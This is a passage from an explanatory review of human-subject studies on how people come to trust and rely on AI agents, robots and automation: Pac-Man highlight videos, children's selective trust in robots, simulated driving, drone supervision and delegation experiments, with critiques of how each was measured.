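| Random clips | 0.54 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Highlights | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.78 |
| Random clips with heat maps | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Highlights with heat maps | 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.82 |

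Guessing would give 0.50 on average, and three of the four groups did better than that. The interval for the group with random clips and no maps includes 0.50, so the experiment does not show that this group did better than guessing.

Without heat maps, highlights raised the proportion correct from 0.54 to 0.70 (p = 0.014), or roughly one extra correct choice for every two people. With heat maps, the difference between highlights and random clips was smaller, 0.71 against 0.65, and not significant (p = 0.18). Adding heat maps to random clips raised the proportion from 0.54 to 0.65, just short of significance (p = 0.062), and adding them to highlights made almost no difference (p = 0.31).

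These p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, since the same table gives p = 0.965 for a comparison that went against the prediction. One-sided tests check for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values for highlights and heat maps, to about 0.03 and 0.12. This experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that highlights help people choose and weak evidence that heat maps do. The 2018 results, which came from different agents and different people, considerably strengthen the evidence for highlights.

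The agents were the same in every group, so the improvement from 0.54 to 0.70 came entirely from how the researchers edited the videos. Editing can therefore help people choose better, but the seller of a poor agent could probably also influence choices by picking clips. The misleading opening clips from 2018 suggest that this would not be difficult.

### Why the heat maps helped so little

Most participants who had heat maps did not mention them when explaining their choices. Some said the green areas were hard to follow in a video. The maps also did not reliably distinguish between the agent's possible actions. A viewer could see that the agent's network used the area around Pac-Man but not why the agent went left instead of right.

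People also misread the maps, so an explanation can make a poor agent look thoughtful. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when the green was spread over the whole screen, because the agent seemed to be taking more into account. In fact, it had not yet learned which parts of the screen mattered.

Training in AI may help people read the maps correctly. Among the 17 participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those with maps and highlights got 83% of their choices right, while those with highlights alone got 53%. Each group had only four or five such people, so the difference justifies little more than another study, and Huber and colleagues did not test it further.

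The groups ranked differently when asked to describe each agent. People with highlights were significantly better at picking the objects that mattered to an agent, whether or not they also had maps. The group with random clips and maps had the lowest average score on this task, 0.73, compared with 1.5 for random clips alone, but it did somewhat better than the random-clips group at choosing between agents. So understanding what an agent pursues and choosing the right agent may be separate skills.

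Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the heat maps with bar charts that showed how much reward the agent's program predicted from each source, such as eating pills or blue ghosts. The charts helped people identify the agents' priorities in Pac-Man and in a driving simulation. But the researchers did not ask people which agent they would rely on, so the study does not show whether the charts would also have helped them choose better.

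### How the experiment differs from Miller's protocol

Miller presents the 2021 experiment as an example of his within-subject design, but the experiment was simpler. Participants could see the videos while they chose, along with the heat maps if their group had them. They judged each pair once, and there was no separate test phase. Miller's protocol is therefore best read as a proposal based on the experiment rather than an accurate record of it.

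Because the videos were available, participants did not have to remember anything about the agents. The experiment measured how well people could judge two agents from evidence on the screen. This helps us understand someone comparing two products in a shop, but is less informative about a driver who picks a route planner each morning from memory, and whose opinion of it may have faded or changed. It is even less informative about such drivers because the exclusion rule removed anyone who relied on memory.

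Having the explanation at hand is less of a problem here than it would be in Miller's test phase, where it might reveal the agent's answer. The Pac-Man videos showed only past games, so participants had to choose an agent without seeing what it would do in the next one.

As far as the paper describes the procedure, though, no agent went on to play a new game for the participant. The bonus depended on which agent had the higher average in the recorded play, so the choice resembled a quiz question with a small prize. The paper describes choosing an agent to play on one's behalf as identifying the better performing agent. If the bonus had depended on a new game, participants would have been vulnerable to what their agent did, including its bad luck, which is closer to what Miller and Mayer mean by trust.

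Participants judged each pair only once, so their results are not quite reliance scores. The highlights group's score of 0.70 means that people judged 70% of the pairs correctly, not that they gave the better agent 70% of the tasks. A participant who slightly preferred the regular agent would have made the same choice as one who was certain about it.

The study also did not include the trust questionnaire that ends Miller's protocol. Participants instead rated their satisfaction with the videos. In the comparison task, the highlights group chose better than the random-clips group but was not significantly more satisfied. Satisfaction with a video is not the same as trust in an agent, so this result does not show whether perceived and demonstrated trust agreed.

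None of this undermines the main finding that people chose better with highlights. A researcher could follow Miller more closely by showing participants the same videos of the same agents, then taking the videos away and asking participants to assign 20 new games, with a bonus for the points scored in each. That would show whether the benefit of highlights lasts once people can no longer see them.

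### Better at scoring or better at surviving

The 2021 study ranked the agents by points, but a person could reasonably want something else from a Pac-Man player. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, trained three similar agents and measured both their points and how long they survived, averaged over 50 games:

| Agent | Reward during training | Average points | Average steps survived |
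|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | Points, with the most for eating blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power pill | Eating power pills only | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghosts | A small reward for every step without being caught | 944 | 6,490 |

The fear-ghosts agent scored less than half as many points as the blue-ghost agent but survived about nine times as long. The blue-ghost agent scored about 20 times as many points per step. Which agent is better depends on whether the player needs points or time. This difficulty arises when the experimenter gives agents different goals. Comparing an agent with a noisy copy of itself usually avoids the problem, because the copy is likely to be worse by most standards.

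For each pair, participants in the 2023 study chose one agent to get more points and one to survive longer. The blue-ghost and power pill agents survived for almost the same time, so the researchers did not count the survival choice for that pair. This left five choices per person, each worth 5 cents if correct.

The study tested counterfactual explanations, which show a scene from the game next to an altered version in which the agent would have made a different move. Suppose Pac-Man takes a detour to a pill. If the agent would have gone straight there in a version of the scene without a ghost, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour. One group saw altered scenes made by a new method, another saw altered scenes made by an older method, and a control group saw only the original scenes.

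The new pictures helped people understand the agents. Participants got a point for each agent if they identified the object it mainly pursued or avoided. The average score was 1.65 out of 3 with the new method, compared with 0.8 in the control group. But the groups did not differ significantly in choosing agents.

According to Huber and colleagues, this happens because people often wrongly assume that an agent that survives longer will also collect more points. An aggressive agent can earn far more by eating blue ghosts. The participant in 2018 who expected the best agent's risky turns to end its play early seems to have reasoned the same way. To choose well, people need to know what the agent does and whether that behaviour serves their goal.

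Suppose someone correctly sees that the fear-ghosts agent survives longest but wrongly assumes that it also scores highest. She gets both survival questions right and both points questions about that agent wrong. On the last question, which compares the blue-ghost and power-pill agents, she has to guess because the two survive equally long. On average she gets 2.5 out of 5, the same as if she had guessed every time. Her overall score would therefore hide what she knows about survival, which would show only if the points and survival questions were scored separately.

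Finding no effect is not strong evidence that counterfactual pictures cannot help people choose. The researchers had calculated that they needed 28 people in each group, but exclusions left only 23 in the group with the new pictures, while all 30 remained in the control group. People could be excluded for never looking at the counterfactual pictures, a rule that could not apply to the control group. This may have left unusually attentive people in the new-picture group, though that should, if anything, have improved their choices. The pictures were also imperfect. When the researchers fed scenes altered by the new method back to the Pac-Man agents, the agents made the intended move only 46% to 59% of the time.

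As the paper describes it, the 2021 question asked participants which agent they would like to play on their behalf, or which performed better, without mentioning points or survival. If the fear-ghosts agent was a cautious player with a low score, like the one in the 2023 study, some participants may have chosen it because they wanted Pac-Man to stay alive. The researchers would have marked that choice as wrong even though the participant had judged the agent correctly. Stating the goal in the question, as the 2023 study did, prevents this. The two fear-ghosts agents had different rewards, though, so the 2021 one may not have survived nearly as long.

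## Young children choosing between an accurate and an inaccurate robot

In the selective-trust task, which developmental psychologists have long used, a child sees two people name familiar things, one correctly and the other wrongly, and then decides which of them to ask about something new. The child has to choose from memory, like participants in Miller's test phase and unlike those in the Pac-Man experiments, who could watch the agents' videos while they chose. More recent studies replace one or both people with robots.

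### Whom to ask and whom to believe

A well-known version comes from *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005), which reports three experiments with 119 children. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) describes the first experiment. Three- and four-year-olds watched a film of two strangers naming three familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The strangers then gave conflicting names for unfamiliar objects. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the accurate stranger and to believe that stranger's names, but three-year-olds showed no preference.

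Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, showed children films in which two women in different-coloured shirts sit at a table and a man puts down an object, such as a brush. One woman says it is a brush and the other says it is a plate. After four familiar objects, the experimenter shows the child a photograph of something strange, such as a part from a toilet, and asks which woman the child would like to ask about it (the *ask* question). The film then continues, and each woman gives the object a different made-up name. The experimenter asks, for example, "What do you think it's called, a danu or a modi?" (the *endorse* question). The child answers both questions for each of four strange objects.

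The ask question comes before any answer, so the child can rely only on what she remembers of the two women. The researchers counterbalanced which woman was accurate.

The endorse question gives the child only a little more to judge, since nobody can tell whether "danu" is a better name than "modi". Questions about familiar objects could not measure reliance, because the children already knew what a brush was. When one woman was always right and the other always wrong, every child agreed with the accurate one about every familiar object.

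Children consider how informative a speaker has been as well as how accurate. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, one character made only statements that had to be true and so taught the children nothing, while the other gave real information that the children could not check. Children preferred to ask and believe the informative character, and did so consistently by age five. A child's choice of whom to ask therefore reflects how useful the child expects a source to be, which includes more than how often it is right.

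The child also has nothing to lose on the ask question. Pasquini's team had both women answer no matter which one the child picked, and the names were made up, so the child couldn't get them wrong. She may well care about learning the real word, but she is hardly vulnerable in the sense that Mayer and Miller require. Her choice shows which woman she prefers as a source, which is weaker than demonstrated trust.

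### Two robots that differ in accuracy

Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman, psychologists at the University of Michigan, published a study with robots, *Robot teachers for children?*, in 2020. According to Young (2020), in *What makes a good robot teacher?*, 60 three-year-olds watched videos of two Nao robots, one purple and one orange. Naos are small humanoid robots with eyes, limbs and a moving head. A woman sitting between the robots asked them to name familiar objects, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot always answered correctly and the other always answered wrongly. There were four of these naming videos, according to BOLD's *The social robot teacher*, an account written before the study was published.

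The children then saw unfamiliar objects, including blobby plastic ones. A researcher asked which robot they would ask for help with these objects. After both robots had given made-up names, the researcher asked which name was right.

Children preferred to learn from the accurate robot. The researchers varied which colour of robot was accurate, so the preference must have come from the robots' answers. This design is close to Jacovi and colleagues' causal test of warranted trust, except that it compares different children instead of the same child before and after a robot's accuracy changes.

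Young's account gives the direction of the preference but no percentages. For a rough comparison, three-year-olds in Pasquini's study chose the always-accurate woman on 70% of ask questions and 67% of endorse questions. The figures could be higher or lower with robots. Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019), in *What? That's not a chair!*, had also found that three- to five-year-olds judged a robot by its past errors, much as they would a person, but other findings from research with human speakers did not replicate with robots.

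### Whether the robots seemed to have minds

Brink and Wellman also asked the children whether the robots could think and make choices, and whether they could feel pain or fear. Children who believed more strongly that the robots could think and make choices were more likely to favour the accurate one. Brink and Wellman had reported the same link in an earlier conference abstract, *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots* (2018).

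Their second experiment used another 47 three-year-olds and two machines that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins. A hand pulled a string to make each machine speak, in the same robotic voice as before. The children could tell which machine had been right but did not consistently trust it afterwards. The machines had no faces, did not interact with the woman, and needed someone to pull a string, so they differed from the robots in several ways at once. The result therefore doesn't show that children must see a mind in a machine before they take its accuracy into account. Within this second group, beliefs about the machines' minds made no difference to which one a child chose.

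In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed six- to nine-year-olds pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour and told them what each robot could do. On factual questions, children trusted a robot that could remember things and make choices more than one that could feel love or sadness. They had no such preference in a social task. Because the robots looked alike, this is better evidence that beliefs about a robot's mind can cause trust. However, these children were older, and they chose from descriptions, with no record of each robot's right and wrong answers.

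Pasquini's team found little sign that children's selective trust in human speakers depends on sophisticated ideas about minds. They tested whether children understood that people can hold false beliefs, for example that a friend would expect to find crayons in a crayon box that actually held candles. After the team controlled for age, this understanding did not predict whom the children trusted.

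Children can also trust one robot more than another because of its manner, even when both are equally accurate. Breazeal, Harris and colleagues (2016) introduced three- to five-year-olds to two robots, one of which responded to the child more promptly and attentively. The children preferred to ask and believe the more responsive robot. This seems similar to Ruth choosing a route planner because its map was attractive.

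### A robot against a human

A study that compares a robot with a person is harder to interpret, because a child may simply like robots or be used to learning from people. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a human naming objects. Either only the human was reliable, only the robot was, or, as a check for such a preference, both were. Children preferred names from whichever had been right before, but when both had been right they leaned towards the robot. So when only the robot was accurate, some children may have chosen it because they generally liked it more.

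In Li and Yow's (2024) *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, each of 120 Singaporean children aged three to five met only one informant, either a robot or a human. Children trusted accurate robots about as much as accurate humans. When the informant was inaccurate, the younger children trusted a human more than a robot, while the older children trusted them about equally.

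The newest study, *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), also found a change with age. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to endorse a competent robot over an incompetent human. Five-year-olds endorsed the accurate robot even though it showed few signs of having a mind. If that holds up, the need Brink and Wellman found for a robot to seem to have a mind may apply mostly to three-year-olds.

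Mao (2025), in *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?*, tested 107 Chinese children with an average age of about five and a half. The children met a new Nao robot and a new woman for each of four subjects: object names, physical science, life science and mathematics. For 51 children the robots were always right and the women always wrong, and for the other 56 it was the reverse. In each subject the children answered questions about three unfamiliar things.

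Children generally preferred the accurate informant, whether robot or human, most clearly for object names. Mao also tested how well they could reason about what people and robots want, know and believe. When the robot was the accurate one, children with higher scores on these tests were less likely to trust it selectively. This does not quite contradict Brink and Wellman, who asked how much of a mind children thought a robot had, not how well they could reason about minds. The comparison of robots with humans is uneven, since Mao showed the robots as still pictures with synthetic voices and the women on video.

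### When asking and endorsing diverge

The ask and endorse questions gave similar answers in most of Pasquini's results. The table shows how often 20 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds chose the more accurate woman, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| How often the two women were right | Age 3: ask | Age 3: endorse | Age 4: ask | Age 4: endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 70% | 67% | 84% | 88% |
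| 100% and 25% | 65% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 61% | 50% | 85% | 80% |

The match may be partly due to consistency. A child who has just asked for the woman in pink may stick with her once both have answered.

Pairing a robot with a human produces clearer differences. In *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2023), a robot pointed at a toy in a transparent box while a human pointed at an empty one. When the boxes were opaque, three-year-olds asked the robot for help more often than the human. But once both had pointed, the children were equally likely to accept either location. They also identified the robot as the accurate one, so they had not forgotten. Perhaps a person's pointing is hard for a small child to ignore. A researcher who used only the endorse question (whose location the child accepts) would have missed that these children preferred to ask the robot.

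Mao found a difference in the opposite direction. On physical science, children tended to ask the robot even when it had been wrong before, but then believed the woman. They may have expected a robot to know about physical things. They could also judge the answer as well as its source, because the questions were about things like whether a red object floats or sinks. They can't do that with meaningless words like "danu" and "modi".

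Children's choices of which agent to ask matched the agents' accuracy records more closely than their endorsements did in the robot-pointer study, but less closely on Mao's physical science questions, so asking is not always the more careful choice. The ask question is still the closer match for someone who wants to know which agent people will hand a task to, because people also make that choice without an answer to inspect.

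### Always right against always wrong

Most of these experiments compare an informant who is always right with one who is always wrong. Pasquini and colleagues point out that children rarely meet such a contrast in everyday life. Adults choosing between real AI systems rarely do either. An always-wrong speaker, unlike a mediocre one, may also seem to be joking or lying, for example when she calls a brush a plate. Stower's team found that children judged an unreliable human to be acting on purpose, but did not judge an unreliable robot that way.

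When the gap in accuracy between the two women was narrower, three-year-olds chose the more accurate one more often than chance if she had made no mistakes, but not if she had made one mistake in four. Some of them protested that both women were "not very good". Three-year-olds seem to have trusted only a speaker who had never been wrong. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman even when she had made a mistake, which suggests that they compared how often each woman was wrong.

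A second experiment, with 52 children in the analysis, narrowed the gap further, to 75% against 25%. Four-year-olds endorsed the better woman's names more often than chance but did not ask her more often. (The paper's discussion says at one point that they did prefer to ask her, which contradicts its results.) Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) also found that four-year-olds endorsed the better speaker at 75% against 25%, even when she had a foreign accent. Three-year-olds in Pasquini's second experiment could say which woman was better but did not ask or endorse her more often than chance. A trust questionnaire would have shown only that they knew who was better.

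Even 75% against 25% is a much wider gap than the one between the two route planners, Agent A and Agent B, which are on time on 80% and 60% of trips. Suppose two people each watch four independent trips by each planner. One person picks the planner with fewer late trips and guesses if they are tied, so she will pick Agent A 73% of the time. The other trusts only a planner that has never been late and guesses if both or neither qualify, so he will pick Agent A 64% of the time. After 20 trips with each planner, she will pick Agent A about 92% of the time and he about 51%, because by then both planners will almost certainly have been late at least once. If Agent A were always on time and Agent B always late, both people would pick Agent A every time, and their choices would not show that they follow different rules.

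## Choosing between an agent and oneself

The three-year-olds who protested that both women were "not very good" still had to ask one of them about the strange object. A driver who distrusts both route planners would also have to pick one, and her reliance score would not show her distrust. Some researchers avoid this problem by having participants choose between using the agent and doing the task themselves. A driver who has only Agent B and still plans every trip herself may well distrust it. Two studies described later use related choices. One ends with delegation in a gridworld, and the other lets people opt out of using any AI adviser.

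### The trust fall

The trust fall, the 2016 test by David Miller (not the Miller of the two-agent protocol) and colleagues, is named after the team-building exercise in which a person falls backwards and relies on others to catch them. The researchers put 42 people aged 18 to 74 in a full-vehicle driving simulator with a self-driving system.

In the first stage, drivers learned what the system could do by encountering situations such as a road without lane markings, a lane closed for construction and a red light. Half of the drivers had a system that handled most of these situations itself. The other half had a weaker one that, for example, shut down and returned control to the driver where the lane markings ended. The researchers also varied how much the dashboard showed about hazards and the car's planned actions.

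In the second stage, the fall itself, another car suddenly cut in ahead. Both systems would have avoided a collision, and the researchers had arranged the event so that no driver could hit the other car. Drivers showed trust by leaving their own car to respond. Thirty of the 42 drivers (71%) took evasive action instead.

Drivers with the weaker system intervened somewhat more often, 17 out of 21 against 13 out of 21, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers expected an immediate threat to produce a truer response than a questionnaire would, but it is unclear how many of the 30 drivers who intervened distrusted the car. Braking when another car cuts in is partly a reflex, so some of them may have braked before choosing between the car and themselves.

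After each event, drivers said whether they had expected the car to handle it or had expected to take over. According to the paper's table, 15 of the 17 drivers who expected the car to handle the cut-in intervened, compared with only 15 of the 25 who expected to take over. It would be odd for drivers to intervene more often when they expected the car to cope. The table's "yes" and "no" rows may be the wrong way round, because the researchers also write that few drivers held back when they thought they had to act, which fits the figures only if the rows are swapped. They also write that 13 drivers of the better system held back, but the table counts those 13 as intervening, and the total of 30 interventions is correct only if they did.

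Many of the 42 drivers acted against the expectation they reported, 25 if the labels are right and 17 if they are swapped. Miller cites this experiment as evidence that people's trust ratings do not match their actions. That seems a little strong, since the comparison used a single question that drivers answered after seeing how the event had turned out. Their scores on a longer trust questionnaire, filled in at the end, did not differ significantly between the two systems.

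In the first stage of the experiment, many drivers took over even where the system would have performed flawlessly, so they never saw it succeed. This is another problem that affects any choice between an agent and oneself, because someone who refuses to use the agent may never get the evidence that would change her mind.

### Supervising a swarm of drones

Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, asked 32 people to supervise a swarm of drones that searched for targets. The swarm used what the drones sensed to recommend whether to collect each possible target, and the participant could accept or reject the recommendation.

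Each participant worked with two agents. According to Miller, the researchers made one agent less reliable by adding noise to its answers, and they counterbalanced the order in which participants used them. On each task, participants chose between the agent and their own judgement, never between the two agents. They also filled in a trust questionnaire at intervals. The researchers therefore had each participant's trust ratings and reliance rate for both the better agent and the worse one.

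When the swarm was more reliable, people correctly accepted its advice more often but correctly rejected it less often. Their response times did not change significantly. People can make better decisions overall even when they correctly reject advice less often. Suppose an operator can't tell good advice from bad and accepts 60% of the recommendations from a swarm that is right 60% of the time. Out of 100 recommendations, she accepts 36 of the 60 right ones and rejects 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so she makes 52 correct decisions. With a swarm that is right 90% of the time, she accepts 90% of the recommendations. She now accepts 81 of the 90 right ones and rejects 1 of the 10 wrong ones, so she makes 82 correct decisions, even though she catches only 10% of the errors instead of 40%.

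Because participants saw the recommendation before they decided, some of their acceptances may have been agreement and not reliance.

### How much of the effect goes through trust

Hussein and colleagues mainly wanted to know why people rely more on a more reliable agent. Reliability may raise trust, which then leads people to rely on the agent. Reliability may also affect reliance in a way that a trust questionnaire does not measure, for example if people repeat whatever worked last time. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the total effect goes through trust.

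Suppose that drivers use both route planners and can always plan a trip themselves instead. With invented figures, the analysis goes as follows:

1. **Measure the total effect.** Drivers hand 50% of their trips to Agent B and 70% to Agent A. The better planner's extra reliability raises reliance by 20 percentage points.
2. **Measure the effect on trust.** On a seven-point scale, drivers give Agent B an average of 4 and Agent A an average of 5.5, a difference of 1.5 points.
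3. **Estimate the link from trust to reliance.** Some drivers' trust differs a lot between the planners and other drivers' trust hardly differs. The analyst checks whether a bigger difference in trust goes with a bigger difference in reliance. Say that each extra point of trust goes with 8 extra percentage points of reliance.
4. **Split the total.** The effect through trust is 1.5 × 8 = 12 percentage points. The other 8 points are the direct effect, which is the increase in reliance that the analyst would predict for a driver who trusted both planners equally.

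The analyst then tests whether the 12 points could plausibly be due to chance. In the drone experiment, the effect through trust was statistically significant. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether this effect exists. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that it can occur only if the operator faces a clear choice and relying on the machine carries some risk. If they are right, studies without a real choice or real stakes could miss the effect.

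A statistically significant effect through trust may still be a small part of the total effect. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), 17 people did a task with a robot that kept them waiting for different lengths of time. Longer waits lowered trust (a standardised coefficient of −0.26) and reliance (−0.39). The paper reports a mediation effect of 0.28, but this is probably the link from trust to reliance, since an effect of longer waits through lower trust should be negative. If so, the effect through trust is −0.26 × 0.28, or about −0.07, which is less than a fifth of the total.

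### What the analysis can't establish about causes

Hussein and colleagues conclude that trust is "not a mere by-product of the interaction" and can help predict reliance. The prediction is well supported, but it is less certain that trust causes reliance. The researchers controlled the swarm's reliability, so they can say that reliability changed both trust and reliance. They did not control trust, so the link between trust and reliance in step 3 is a correlation that something else could produce.

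For example, a participant who watches closely will notice more of the noisy agent's mistakes. She may overrule it more often because she has counted those mistakes, and her low trust rating may reflect only the same count. The analysis would then attribute part of her behaviour to trust, even though her rating had no influence on what she did.

Reliance may also influence trust. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, describes a feedback loop in which people's view of the automation's performance shapes their trust, and their trust shapes how they use it. Thomas Sheridan suggested earlier that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to trust it. Repeated questionnaires help somewhat, because a researcher can compare each rating with the choices that follow it, but earlier choices may also have shaped the rating.

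Because a questionnaire measures trust imperfectly, the analysis will also tend to err in the other direction, counting some of the influence of trust as a direct effect of reliability. Finding a direct effect therefore doesn't prove that people relied on the agent for reasons other than trust.

A more convincing test would change trust without changing the agent's reliability. A researcher could give half of the drivers Agent B with its usual plain map and the other half Agent B with Agent A's attractive map. If the attractive map raised both trust and reliance, trust would be a likely cause of the reliance. The researcher would still have to check that drivers did not rely on the agent more because the attractive map was easier or more pleasant to use.

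Trust is much more weakly related to dependence when different people are compared. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected published correlations between how much people said they trusted a system and how much they depended on it. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted average of 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

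This does not contradict the drone experiment, which compared each participant's responses to one agent with their responses to another. One person may rate their trust in most machines around 6 out of 7 and still do most things by hand, while another rates their trust around 3 and uses machines constantly. Each may rely a bit more on whichever machine they trust more, but a comparison between the two people would show higher trust going with lower reliance.

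### Beliefs and self-confidence, trial by trial

People's confidence in their own ability could explain why the second person uses the machines more. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured both this confidence and people's beliefs about an AI assistant in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Their 240 American participants used what they believed was one assistant for three tasks. The researchers scripted its answers to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning tasks and 90% of the questions about pictures.

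Each participant did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in counterbalanced order. On each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. Either way, they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. Unlike the drivers in the trust fall, people who refused the AI's help could still learn how good it was. After every trial, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 on top of a base payment of £2.25, so the stakes were high for a study of this kind.

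People delegated more when they thought the AI would be right and less when they felt confident themselves. In a model that included both ratings, a ten-point rise in belief that the AI would be right multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.21, and a ten-point rise in self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.86. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would delegate 55% of the time after the first change alone and 46% after the second alone.

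Belief about the AI has a larger coefficient than self-confidence (1.92, against −1.54), but each has a standard error of about 0.3, so the difference in size could be due to chance. Biswas and colleagues describe belief about the AI as the dominant influence, but a researcher who ignored self-confidence would leave out something that may matter almost as much as trust.

Delegation also varied by task. In a model that didn't include self-confidence, among people who gave the AI the same chance of being right, the odds of delegating were about twice as high for a travel plan as for a grammar question, and about three times as high for a question about a picture as for a grammar question. Perhaps people felt surer of their grammar, or found planning a day's itinerary more tedious. The study can't separate these reasons. It also can't separate the effect of the task from that of the AI's accuracy,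 because each task had only one level of accuracy.

### Slow learning and first impressions

A refusal to delegate may also reflect what someone believed about the agent before seeing it do anything. Biswas and colleagues measured people's general willingness to trust automation on a five-point scale. Each additional point on the scale was associated with a starting belief about the AI's accuracy that was about 8 points higher.

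Participants corrected these beliefs only slowly with experience. Before each task, they said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. From this, the researchers worked out how firmly each participant held their starting belief, measured as a number of earlier answers. For example, someone might think the AI is right 70% of the time and hold this belief as firmly as if she had seen nine earlier answers. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, one wrong answer should lower her estimate to 63% (6.3 right answers out of 10). On average, participants moved only about half as far as the rule required, which would leave her at about 66%. Noise in participants' answers to the hypothetical questions may explain some of the shortfall, since it pulls estimates like this one towards zero.

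Beliefs also seemed to carry over from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next. Much of this probably reflects lasting differences between optimists and sceptics, because the link nearly disappeared when the researchers compared each person only with themselves. Better evidence for a small carry-over is that people's starting beliefs were about 5 points higher when the AI had just been right 90% of the time than when it had been right 30% of the time. Optimism can't explain that difference, because the researchers assigned the order of the tasks at random.

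General attitudes to automation bias the measure less when people choose between two agents than when they choose between an agent and themselves. A sceptic is likely to be sceptical of both agents, but when the alternative is to rely on themselves, the same scepticism makes them less inclined to choose the agent.

### Same trust, different reliance

Suppose Helen and Mark both think Agent A will get them to work on time on 75% of trips. They earn 10p for each trip that arrives on time and lose 10p for each late one, so both expect to make 5p per trip with Agent A. Helen thinks she would be on time on 85% of trips if she planned them herself, which would earn her 7p per trip. Mark thinks he would be on time on 60%, which would earn him 2p per trip. If both want to earn as much as possible, Helen plans every trip herself and Mark gives every trip to Agent A. Helen's reliance score is then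 0% and Mark's is 100%, although they trust the agent equally.

Effort and enjoyment can reverse both choices without changing either person's opinion of Agent A. If Helen would pay 3p a trip to avoid the effort of planning, doing it herself is worth only 4p to her, so she uses Agent A. If Mark would give up 4p a trip for the pleasure of using maps, planning is worth 6p to him, so he does it himself.

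Real choices are less all-or-nothing than this, but the estimates from the three-task study imply a sizeable gap. Suppose two people agree about the AI's accuracy, but one rates her own ability at 90 and the other rates his at 50. If she delegates half of her tasks, he would be expected to delegate about 65% of his.

Patton reviews experiments on industrial automation from the 1990s by John Lee and Neville Moray and by Victor Riley, who found that people tend to work by hand when they have more confidence in themselves than trust in the machine. In Patton's first experiment, on managing a warehouse, the more people's trust exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used the automation. The reverse of Helen's case also happens. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, describes simulations of a pasteurisation plant in which operators turned to unreliable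 automation during faults they could not manage by hand.

Self-confidence is also a poor guide to skill. Riley found that people's confidence influenced their use of automation but did not accurately reflect their competence. Suppose Helen is actually on time for only 70% of the trips she plans. She would do better with Agent A, which manages 80%. She underestimates the agent by only 5 points but overestimates herself by 15. If the researcher recorded only that she refused a trustworthy agent, her choice would look like unwarranted distrust, even though it came mostly from overconfidence.

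The researcher has to measure how well each participant does alone, because the right choice between an agent and oneself can differ from person to person. Someone who is on time on 90% of her own trips is right to refuse Agent A, whereas Agent A is a better choice than Agent B for everyone. Patton cites a study in which operators felt more confident in themselves if they had done the task by hand before using the automation, so the researcher should also counterbalance the order of solo and agent trials.

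The researcher can also give each participant both agents in turn, as Hussein and colleagues did. Helen's confidence in her own planning should be much the same whichever agent she is offered, so any difference in how often she uses them should come mainly from what she thinks of the agents. But this works only if her confidence isn't so high or so low that she treats both agents the same way. If she expects Agent A to be on time on 75% of trips, Agent B on 55% and herself on 85%, she will refuse both agents every time, and her two reliance scores will be the same even though she thinks Agent A is better.

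## Choosing between an agent's old and updated versions

Someone choosing between two versions of the same agent doesn't have to compare either with her own skill. But she may favour the newer version before seeing it work, because people usually expect updates to be improvements. If the newer version is better, a person who always picks it will get a high reliance score whether or not she can judge which version is better.

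In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this kind of choice with updates that sometimes made the agent worse. Participants corrected an agent's play, saw how it had changed, and then adopted the new version or kept the old one. The experiment belongs to the same line of research as the Pac-Man studies.

### How corrections changed the agent

The agent moved around a gridworld, a game board made of squares. At each step it could go forward, turn left, turn right or pick up a ball. The game ended when it reached a goal square or had taken 70 steps. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. An agent that collected two blue balls and a green one in 30 steps scored 8 + 2 − 3 = 7. A shortcut through one lava square raised the score only if it saved more than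 30 steps.

The researchers had trained six agents, each with different rewards. For example, some had learned to avoid lava more strongly than others, and they valued the balls differently. The researchers judged all six by the scoring rule above, which participants knew.

After a tutorial, a quiz and three practice games, each participant went through five rounds. In each round she watched the current agent play, reviewed its moves and marked what it should have done instead. A program then compared all her corrections so far with what some of the other pre-trained agents would have done in the same positions. The agent that matched the most corrections became the update.

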